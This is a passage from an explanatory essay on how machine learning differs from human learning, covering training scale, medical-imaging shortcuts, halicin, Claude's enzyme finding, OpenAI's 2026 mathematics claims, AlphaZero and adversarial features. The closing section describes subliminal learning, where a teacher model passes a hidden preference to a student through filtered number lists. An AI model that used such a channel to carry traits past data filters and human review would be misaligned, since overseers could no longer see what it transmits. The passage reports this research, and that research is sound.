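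*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses that daily rate to convert training data into years of human experience, counting each token as a word. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on the equivalent of 730 years, and a small model in Meta's Llama 3.2 series on more than 800,000. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, equivalent to nearly three million years at the same rate.

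Besides its weights, a model has a context window, the text it can refer to directly while working on a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 1,000,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At about 1.3 tokens per word, a million tokens is about 770,000 words, or seven or eight novels.

A model's million-token window is more like a book lying open on a desk than like the four items a person can hold in mind, so comparing their sizes is not quite fair. A reader can turn back to an earlier page but sees only one page at a time, while a model can draw on widely separated passages at once when it calculates the next token. Developers report that models do this well. According to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, Google's model scored 95.2% on GraphWalks,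 a test of reasoning over 256,000 to a million tokens.

### Copies that pool what they learn

One computer working through 32 trillion tokens in sequence would take far too long, so developers split the work among thousands of chips. Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Because the hardware is digital, the same model can run on many machines with exactly the same weights. Each copy processes different data and calculates a change for every weight. The machines average these changes, and every copy applies the average. If one copy calculates an increase of 0.04 for a weight and another calculates a decrease of 0.02, both copies raise it by 0.01. The copies stay identical, and each has learned from data it never processed.

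Averaging works because each weight does the same job in every copy, whereas no connection in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in anyone else's. Hinton calls computation "mortal" when it relies on the quirks of one piece of hardware, as a brain's does, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. A learner can acquire that knowledge only by imitating what the teacher produces, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

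Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, roughly quantified the human limit by dividing the rate at which an intelligence computes by the rate at which it communicates, a ratio he called the embodiment factor. He assumed that a desktop computer performs 10 billion operations a second and communicates 1 billion bits a second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person, he assumed 10¹⁸ operations a second and about 100 bits a second for talking or reading, which gives 10¹⁶. He compared a person to a Formula 1 engine in a car with tyres as narrow as a bicycle's.

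The brain figure is an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, which may be far more than the useful work a brain does, and Lawrence puts a question mark beside it. The computer in his comparison is also out of date. A modern data-centre chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second and exchanges 10¹³ bits a second with other chips has a factor of 100. But even if the brain figure is a million times too high, the human factor is still 10¹⁰.

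At Lawrence's rates, people communicate too slowly to pool knowledge as Hinton's copies do. Sending one change for each of 100 billion weights, at 16 bits per weight, takes 1.6 trillion bits. The desktop computer's connection would carry that in under half an hour, but a person communicating 100 bits a second would need about 500 years.

People partly make up for slow speech by working out what others already know. Lawrence argues that slow speech forces each person to keep a mental model of everyone else, which lets a few words convey a lot. A glance across a dinner table may be enough to tell a husband that his wife wants to go home. This works well between people who already share most of the relevant knowledge, but it helps little in teaching someone quantum mechanics.

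Hinton sometimes puts his argument more strongly, as when he says in Brown's report, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." That is true of copies training together. But copies of a released model usually run with fixed weights, so the others don't learn what one picks up in a conversation unless the developers later train on it. If copies train separately for a long time, their weights can also become so different that averaging them gives a worse model than either.

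By the strict definition, pooling changes what a machine can know only in degree, because a person who lived for three million years could read the same text. But even with that much time, two people could not merge what they had learned.

### Learning from less

People also use far more cues than they can hold in mind. Someone who recognises a friend across a street combines the outline of the face, the walk, the hair and other details that nobody could fully list. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. The brain can combine cues very well. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by looking at it and feeling it at the same time. The volunteers weighted each sense by its reliability and came close to the best accuracy that the two could yield together.

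So people, like machines, can combine thousands of weak cues. The limit of four items applies to what people can deliberately examine and put into words. But machines can combine any cues that can be recorded as numbers, including ones that no human sense picks up, such as the readings of 10,000 genes. A person looking at those readings in a spreadsheet has to rely on working memory.

People also need far fewer examples, and young children get better at learning as they go. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo may repeat it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change using checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months had marked the words their child could say.

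In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word rise with age to the power κ. If every hearing of the word adds equally to learning it, κ is 1, so a κ above 1 means that later hearings add more. His estimates for children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds multiply by about 2.7 between the ages of 20 and 22 months, compared with 1.1 if κ were 1. When he trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child hears by the age of three, their κ stayed close to 1.

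The children's learning may accelerate partly because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow. They can also use the language they already have to learn new words. A child who hears "the ibex is eating" can work out that an ibex is an animal. Frank's evidence comes from fitting curves rather than from an experiment. The checklists record what children say, so a child who only becomes more talkative will seem to be learning faster. His models were also small. He grants that language models can learn from examples within their context, but says that this ability usually emerges only after training on vastly more data than children receive.

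Word counts probably exaggerate the gap between children and models. A child who hears "cup" is often looking at one, and can ask for it and see what happens. *Reading Without a Reader* treats its own comparison with children as illustrative for this reason. But blind children learn to talk too, so sight cannot explain the whole gap. Evolution may also have prepared children to learn language, as Griffiths suggests. *Baby Scale* (2026) lists the data as a likely cause, along with the models' design and training, which developers can change.

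Developers have a commercial reason to make models learn more from limited text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. The team asked how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens. That is about 150 million words, which is within the range of estimates for how many words a 13-year-old has encountered.

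Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work which found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, after which the gains shrink quickly. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, too many passes made the models worse, because they fitted the quirks of their training text and lost accuracy on new text. Stronger weight decay helped. It pulls every weight towards zero at each training step, so a pattern has to keep recurring for the model to retain it. The best weight decay value for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one.

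They also trained several models from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. Hinton's method of averaging the weights would not work, because a given weight has a different function in each model. Kim and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that a single model tends to learn one of several features that would each be sufficient, while other models happen to learn different ones. Averaging the predictions helps in the same way as adding a second scanner, whose errors differ from those of the first.

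The team estimates that, with both changes and larger models, a model could reach the same loss with 5.17 times less data than the standard method needs. The figure is an extrapolation to unlimited computation, but in practice a single model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. In further training on mathematical text, averaged models did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

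A fivefold reduction in training words is still small compared with the gap between language models and children. Pythia-160m had processed about 230 billion words by the end of its training, about 2,300 times the 100 million that a child may have heard by age 13, yet it chose the wrong sentence in a quarter of the grammar test's pairs. If the same reduction applied to it, it would still need more than 400 times as many words as the child.

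## Which patterns have machines found that people missed, and which turned out false?

The doctor with 10,000 weak cues was an invented example. In real cases, someone has to check whether people had missed the pattern and whether it holds outside the data it came from. It also matters how the system got its result. Some systems have found a pattern in data, as the doctor's program would. Others mainly searched through more candidates than people had time for, and some recent ones have reached a result by reasoning.

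### Eyes and X-rays

Doctors know of no feature that distinguishes a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to distinguish the two, using photographs from 284,335 patients. They then tested it on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

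The network scored an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 for sex in both groups. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, it gave the man's the higher score for being male about 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In UK Biobank, the network's age estimates were off by an average of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age. Its AUC was 0.71 for identifying smokers and 0.70 for predicting heart attacks and similar events in the next five years. The second result was about the same as a standard European risk calculator's, but the test set contained only 150 such events.

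Poplin and colleagues compared the network with chance, not with doctors, so their study does not show that people cannot do the task. They also made heat maps of the image regions that each prediction relied on. Ophthalmologists who examined the maps found that those for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, the maps came from smaller networks that the team trained separately, so the accurate network may have relied on something else.

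Both test groups came from the same two sources as the training photographs. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues trained another model on UK Biobank and tested it on 252 photographs from an eye hospital that had supplied no training data. It classified 79% of them correctly, down from 86.5% on UK Biobank. Its accuracy was 85% for healthy eyes but 69% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, which suggests that the fovea matters too. So the network found a real pattern, but nobody has established what it is.

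More worryingly, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. With chest X-rays from three large collections, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99. It was still at least 0.96 when the team trained a network on one collection and tested it on another. The AUC was 0.91 for X-rays of the hand and 0.92 for X-rays of the neck. Researchers usually cite the paper's 2022 journal version under Judy Gichoya's name.

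The team then checked whether some obvious difference between the groups of patients could explain the result.

| Information available to the model | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray without the bone density information | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age only | 0.61 |

None of these came close to explaining it. The team could also predict race, with an AUC of 0.86, from the internal activity of a network they had trained only to detect disease. A diagnostic program could therefore treat Black patients differently without being given their race, and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray would have no way to notice. Banerjee and colleagues take it as known that clinical experts cannot recognise race from such images, but their list of experiments includes no test of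 radiologists.

In 2024 William Lotter examined two popular collections of chest X-rays and found that technical settings for taking and processing the images influenced models' predictions of patients' race. Some of what looked like a hidden difference between bodies may therefore be a difference in how hospitals X-ray them. When Lotter corrected for the settings, diagnostic models also missed disease less often in the groups where they had performed worst.

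### Halicin

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher gave the antibiotic halicin as an example of AI detecting what humans perhaps cannot. They wrote that researchers trained a network on about 2,000 molecules and then used it to search 61,000 others, only one of which met all the criteria. In the original paper, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues (2020) reported searching far fewer molecules.

Stokes and colleagues first tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli*, and 120 of them (about 5%) stopped it growing. They trained the network on these results and used it to score 6,111 other molecules from a library of drugs and drug candidates, about a tenth of the number given in the book. In the laboratory, 51 of the 99 molecules with the highest scores (about 52%) stopped *E. coli* growing, compared with 2 of the 63 with the lowest.

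People then chose halicin from the successes, partly because it did not resemble known antibiotics. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* reports that in a later search the network scored more than 107 million molecules, and the team found eight more that worked.

Halicin already existed under the name SU3327, a compound that blocks a human enzyme. Nobody had noticed that it killed bacteria, but anyone who tested it on *E. coli* would have found out. It is therefore wrong to say that people "cannot detect" halicin's effect on bacteria.

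It could still be right about whatever regularity the network used to pick out halicin, but that regularity may not have been very unusual. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that halicin has a nitro group (one nitrogen atom bound to two oxygens) on a five-atom ring, as do the existing antibiotics nitrofurantoin and metronidazole. That similarity could have led a chemist to suspect that halicin would work as an antibiotic, whether or not the network used it.

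The resemblance may also be a clue to how halicin works. Bacteria store energy by keeping the acidity different on each side of their membrane. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* summarises the original explanation, which is that halicin collapses this difference. But nitrofurantoin and metronidazole do most of their damage only after bacterial enzymes have altered their nitro group. If halicin also works partly this way, its mechanism is less novel than it first seemed.

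*In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that, in the original tests, halicin worked at low doses against *E. coli* with various resistance genes but did poorly against drug-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The network learned a pattern from data, and it helped mainly by speeding up the search.

### Guessing the results of experiments

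A neuroscientist can read only a small part of their field's research, so predicting experimental results is a good test of whether machines can combine more evidence than people. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024).

The researchers took recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each with the same method but a different result, such as activity in a brain region falling instead of rising. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real. For the language models, the team calculated perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and counted the version with the lower score as the model's choice, without asking it a question. In one example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the original scored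 1.459 and the altered version 2.173, so the model was right.

The models averaged 81% and the human experts 63%. Experts who rated their own knowledge of the topic highly did only slightly better, at 66%. A model that the team trained further on neuroscience papers scored about three percentage points higher than the others. Both the models and the experts were right more often when they were more confident.

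The models seem to have found a real pattern in the data that people mostly miss, but it may be a pattern in the wording of the abstracts rather than in the brain. Someone had to write each false result, and it may read slightly less naturally than the true one for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. The team checked that the models had not simply memorised the abstracts, but that check does not address differences in wording.

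In the follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, researchers trained models on scientific text with the order reversed. These models also did very well on BrainBench, even though nobody learns to read that way. The researchers conclude that language models are general pattern learners that do not depend on the structure of human language. The result is good evidence that the models process text differently from people, but it does not settle what they had learned, because reversing an abstract preserves clues about its wording as well as clues about neurons. A better test would be to have models and experts predict the results of unfinished experiments.

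### An enzyme that several people may have found

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

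Biologists usually search large DNA databases with programs that sort genes by a fixed list of features. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such programs miss any unusual feature that is not on the list, whereas an expert reading the data might spot it. No expert has time to read all the data, so the team gave the job to Claude and told it to look at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

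According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 Claude sessions ran for 21.5 hours and covered 1.94 billion groups of related proteins. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20, a job that would take an expert weeks or months. In one virus, an agent noticed a repeating stretch of about 200 letters of DNA next to the enzyme's gene. Abby Korn, Jason Gill and two colleagues had published that virus's genome in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but had not described the repeats.

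A biologist who looked at the right stretch could have seen the repeats too. Claude's advantage was mostly that it could look in so many places, and even then it was lucky. Anthropic ran the same search ten more times, and none of the runs found the repeats. When the team showed the sequences directly to seven models, the four most capable noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time. But when the team supplied the same DNA in files, along with tools for analysing it, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of its attempts, that model never read enough DNA at once to see more than one copy.

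Soon afterwards, a University of Copenhagen scientist said that he and his colleagues had been giving Claude details of their own research, and that the new finding matched it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, people had already found the pattern but had not published it.

It is harder to say whether Claude's discovery depended on them. The session record shows that the agent spotted the repeats in raw DNA, counted them and measured the gaps before it searched the literature, which suggests that it found them independently. The ten failed reruns are also weak evidence that the answer was not already in the model's weights. Neither fact rules out that something from Copenhagen made an agent more likely to stop at that gene.

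In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers used a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. Yoon and colleagues report that the virus produces large amounts of RNA from the repeats during infection, but nobody knows yet what the system does.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had similar disputes over credit. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The literature search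 was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved any of the problems itself.

OpenAI claimed much more a year later, on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims on famous problems, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles.

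Here the system reasoned. A company spokesperson told *Scientific American* that a single agent with a single instruction produced nearly all the results, though some took several attempts, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's paid service.

The published results also cover only some of the problems OpenAI tried. It had posed roughly 4,000 to the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group of results answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed on as well. Without them, outsiders can't tell what sort of problem the model can't solve.

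OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that the company revised 14 more.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is about 156 results if each of the 372 groups has one main result. Human readers have to check the others, and some of the papers are very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)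 that a senior colleague could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof gives strong assurance that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but the formal statement may not match the one in the paper. For example, if someone leaves a condition out of the definition of a smooth fluid flow, Lean may correctly certify a proof of a different theorem.

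In September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then showed that the computer-checkable proof, written in Lean, does not match the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which it denies.

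OpenAI's next announcement drew even more criticism. In October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms, is mathematically sound. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page proof secret for about a month while checking it. After its release, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, read the material and argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the claim to have solved half of the official prize problem is untrue, and that the work contains few of the new ideas the subject needs. He also wrote that the committee mostly checked whether the Lean code matches the claims in words. His main complaint is that OpenAI exaggerated what it had proved, which is a separate issue from whether the proof contains an error.

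The 2026 results still differ from the GPT-5 episode. Even if a fair number of the unchecked papers turn out to be wrong, machines have now produced many proofs that people had looked for and not found. But the results do not show that machines found a pattern too big for a human mind, because a person with enough time could check each step of a proof.

### The hospital in the picture

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published the best-known case of a medical network that had learned the wrong thing, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new X-rays from both places and from Indiana University. The AUC for pneumonia was 0.93 on the new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.82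 on those from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1% of those from the NIH, so a network could predict pneumonia fairly well just by identifying where an image came from. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this identified the right hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Possible clues include differences in scanners and image processing, and the metal markers that radiographers often place at the edge of the picture.

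The figures show how much a network could gain from this without looking at the lungs. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Pick one image with pneumonia and one without, and have the model give every Mount Sinai image the higher score:

- In 0.92 × 0.80, or about 73% of pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the model ranks them correctly.
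- In about 25% of pairs, both come from the same place, so the model has to guess and is right half the time.
- In the remaining 2% or so, the model ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. A program that used no signs of pneumonia would look like a fairly good diagnostic tool if its users tested it at the same two hospitals.

Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment to confirm that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They selected images so that pneumonia was either equally common in both places or ten times as common in one as in the other. With the tenfold difference, the networks scored better on new images from the same two places, but not on images from Indiana.

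A pattern like this is a shortcut: it predicts well in the training data but fails when conditions change. Researchers have since found many more. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks for detecting the disease on chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to it and failed in new hospitals.

In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues demonstrated the danger by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks probably picked up things that go along with diet, such as the clinic or the patient's background, rather than any effect of beer or beans on the knee.

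### Why discoveries and shortcuts look alike

The same correction procedure produces both the true patterns and the false ones. When a network underestimates the chance of pneumonia in an X-ray from Mount Sinai, the correction strengthens the weights that respond to the hospital's marker along with those that respond to cloudy lungs, much as the spam filter raised the weight of "holiday" along with that of "free". The procedure has no way to favour the weights with a medical reason behind them. The network may even come to rely more on the marker than on the lungs, because the marker looks much the same in every picture while pneumonia varies.

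Using a larger network or more images from the same hospitals would not solve this, and might make the network better at finding the shortcut.

Whether a pattern is a discovery or a shortcut also depends on what people want to use it for. The X-rays do contain information about which hospital took them, so a network that finds it is correct, but it would be a mistake to treat it as information about the lungs. Similarly, the networks in *Reading Race* found a pattern that held across several hospitals but could still be harmful in a program for diagnosing disease.

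Researchers usually test for a shortcut by trying the model where the shortcut should no longer work, such as at a hospital with different equipment. The pneumonia networks lost accuracy under this test. But a model can pass it if the shortcut exists in both places. For example, American hospitals may take X-rays of Black and white patients in systematically different ways. A network that relied on those differences would then work well from one hospital to the next.

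Changing one thing at a time is a stronger test. Researchers can cover the marker in an image, or give the same X-ray the settings of another scanner, and see whether the prediction changes. They can also equalise the disease rates in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did. For halicin, the decisive experiment was to check whether it stopped bacteria growing, which didn't require knowing how the network had chosen it. If the network had relied on an accidental pattern in the first 2,335 tests, most of its top 99 candidates should have failed.

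Correcting a model's use of a shortcut on one set of data may not correct it on another. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues corrected diagnostic models that had been using patients' demographic traits as shortcuts. The corrected models treated groups of patients more equally on data like the training data, but often not on data from new hospitals.

These experiments also require someone to guess what the model might be relying on. That is easy when the cue is a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, but much harder when the model predicts a person's sex from a retinal image. One study points to the optic disc and another to the fovea, and an experimenter wouldn't know what to change in either.

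## Can people understand a pattern once a machine has found it?

Nobody can yet say how the networks tell a man's retina from a woman's. Somebody may one day find the sign and teach it to eye doctors. Doctors might also use such a program for decades without being able to say how it reaches its answers. Or the networks might rely on a distinction that people could never form a concept of, however long they studied the photographs. Only this last possibility would be a difference in kind, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the other two.

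### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good test because players have recorded their ideas for centuries and the best programs have long been stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas missing from human chess, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

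AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search tries out sequences of moves. For each position, the network computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results should give a high total when the idea is present. The spam filter used its weights for words in the same way.

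To find the multipliers, the team compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that its search had also considered. They required that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred sequence, z⁻ for those along a worse one, and v · z for the total that the multipliers v give. If AlphaZero prefers a plan because it makes the pieces more active, multipliers that add up signs of active pieces will meet this condition. Many other sets will meet it too, so the team chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most multipliers at zero. They reversed the inequality to find plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

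Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them. They looked only at positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to win about 61% of the points in a match. The ideas in these positions were therefore ones AlphaZero had learned late in training.

They then tested whether another machine could learn each idea. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the idea. They trained the student on some of these positions, tested it on others, and checked that it improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate ideas.

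Finally, they tested each idea for novelty. They tried to rebuild its set of multipliers from the main patterns of activation produced by AlphaZero's own games, and then from those produced by grandmasters' games. They kept the idea only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

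| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players' score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). If each puzzle were an independent trial and the players had learned nothing, luck would produce a gap at least this wide about once in 50 experiments. Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

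In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, although players normally value a queen at 9 points and the other two pieces at 6 together. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

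The study had no control group, since all four players saw AlphaZero's solutions. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising answers may look harder for surprising moves in general, without having learned any particular idea. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they look for unusual moves anyway. When they taught the student program, they guarded against a similar problem by comparing it with one trained on random positions. A third round in which some grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions would have provided the same check for people. Because only four players took part, the team calls the study a proof of concept.

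The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Its method could find only ideas that take the form of a simple weighted total, and any idea the student program couldn't learn would never have reached the grandmasters.

Even when the players improved, neither they nor the researchers had a good name for what they had learned. The researchers say it is hard to label the ideas without oversimplifying them, and that the common element in two puzzles may not be obvious to a reader. But people often learn from examples without being able to state a rule. Native English speakers say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", but few could explain why. If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's ideas, the gap between them and the machine was one of degree, because a few examples were enough to start closing it.

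### Features that people cannot see

In other cases people can show that a pattern is real, and even use it, but can't learn it by looking at examples. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For instance, a network may label a photograph of a dog as a cat after changes too small for a person to see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these mistakes come from "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label well but can reverse after a tiny change to the image. Many researchers had taken the mistakes for simple faults.

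The doctor's 10,000 weak cues show how a pattern can be both accurate and fragile. If the noise in the cues is independent, a program that adds them up is right 99.4% of the time. Suppose somebody shifts every reading by 0.05 standard deviations towards the condition the patient doesn't have. No single change would stand out, because the readings normally vary 20 times as much between patients. But 0.05 is also the average difference between the two conditions, so patients with one condition now have the typical readings of the other, and the program's accuracy falls to 0.6%. If a program instead used a single cue with a difference of 5 standard deviations, the same shift would lower its accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.3%.

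Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training networks on images that look mislabelled to people. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that a second network, trained only on such pictures, did well on new, unaltered photographs. It should have learned nonsense if the alterations only exploited faults in the first network, so it must have learned something about real cats from pictures in which people see only dogs.

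In one version of the experiment, the team chose the new labels at random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label. In another, each type of animal always received the same wrong label, so the visible animal was misleading. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that networks could learn the invisible features even then. Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing these features from the training images. Networks trained on the altered images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

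The experiments don't show that every adversarial example contains a hidden pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes a second type, "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network's weights rather than a feature of the data. One way to tell the two types apart is to test the altered image on a separately trained network. An image that uses a pattern in the data may well fool both networks, but one that exploits a blind spot in the first network is less likely to fool the second.

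People can make some sense of these images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and chose, from a short list, the label they thought a computer would give. They did better than chance on most of the images. This task is much easier than naming the feature, but the result suggests that human vision sometimes picks up part of what the network uses.

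A feature that predicts "cat" in a collection of photographs may also have little to do with cats. It could come from the cameras or the file compression, just as the pneumonia networks detected which hospital an image came from.

People can't see these features, but they can still describe them in general terms, as in the doctor's example, and measure them with a computer. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this blindness to a mismatch between the human idea of a small change and the structure of the data. Two pictures that differ only by a faint speckle look the same to us, so we miss any information the speckle carries. Looking longer would not help, although an instrument that amplified the speckle might.

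### A love of cats, in three-digit numbers

Language models can pass on information that no reader of their output would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat it with several models.

The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before this training, even though the lists never mentioned an animal.

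Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. Because they start with the same weights, each weight does the same job in both, as it does in Hinton's copies. Telling the teacher to love cats also slightly changes which digits it prefers, and one proposed explanation is that the two preferences are entangled in the weights. Training the student to prefer the same digits would then also push it towards preferring cats. A model with differently arranged weights could learn the digit preference without developing a preference for cats.

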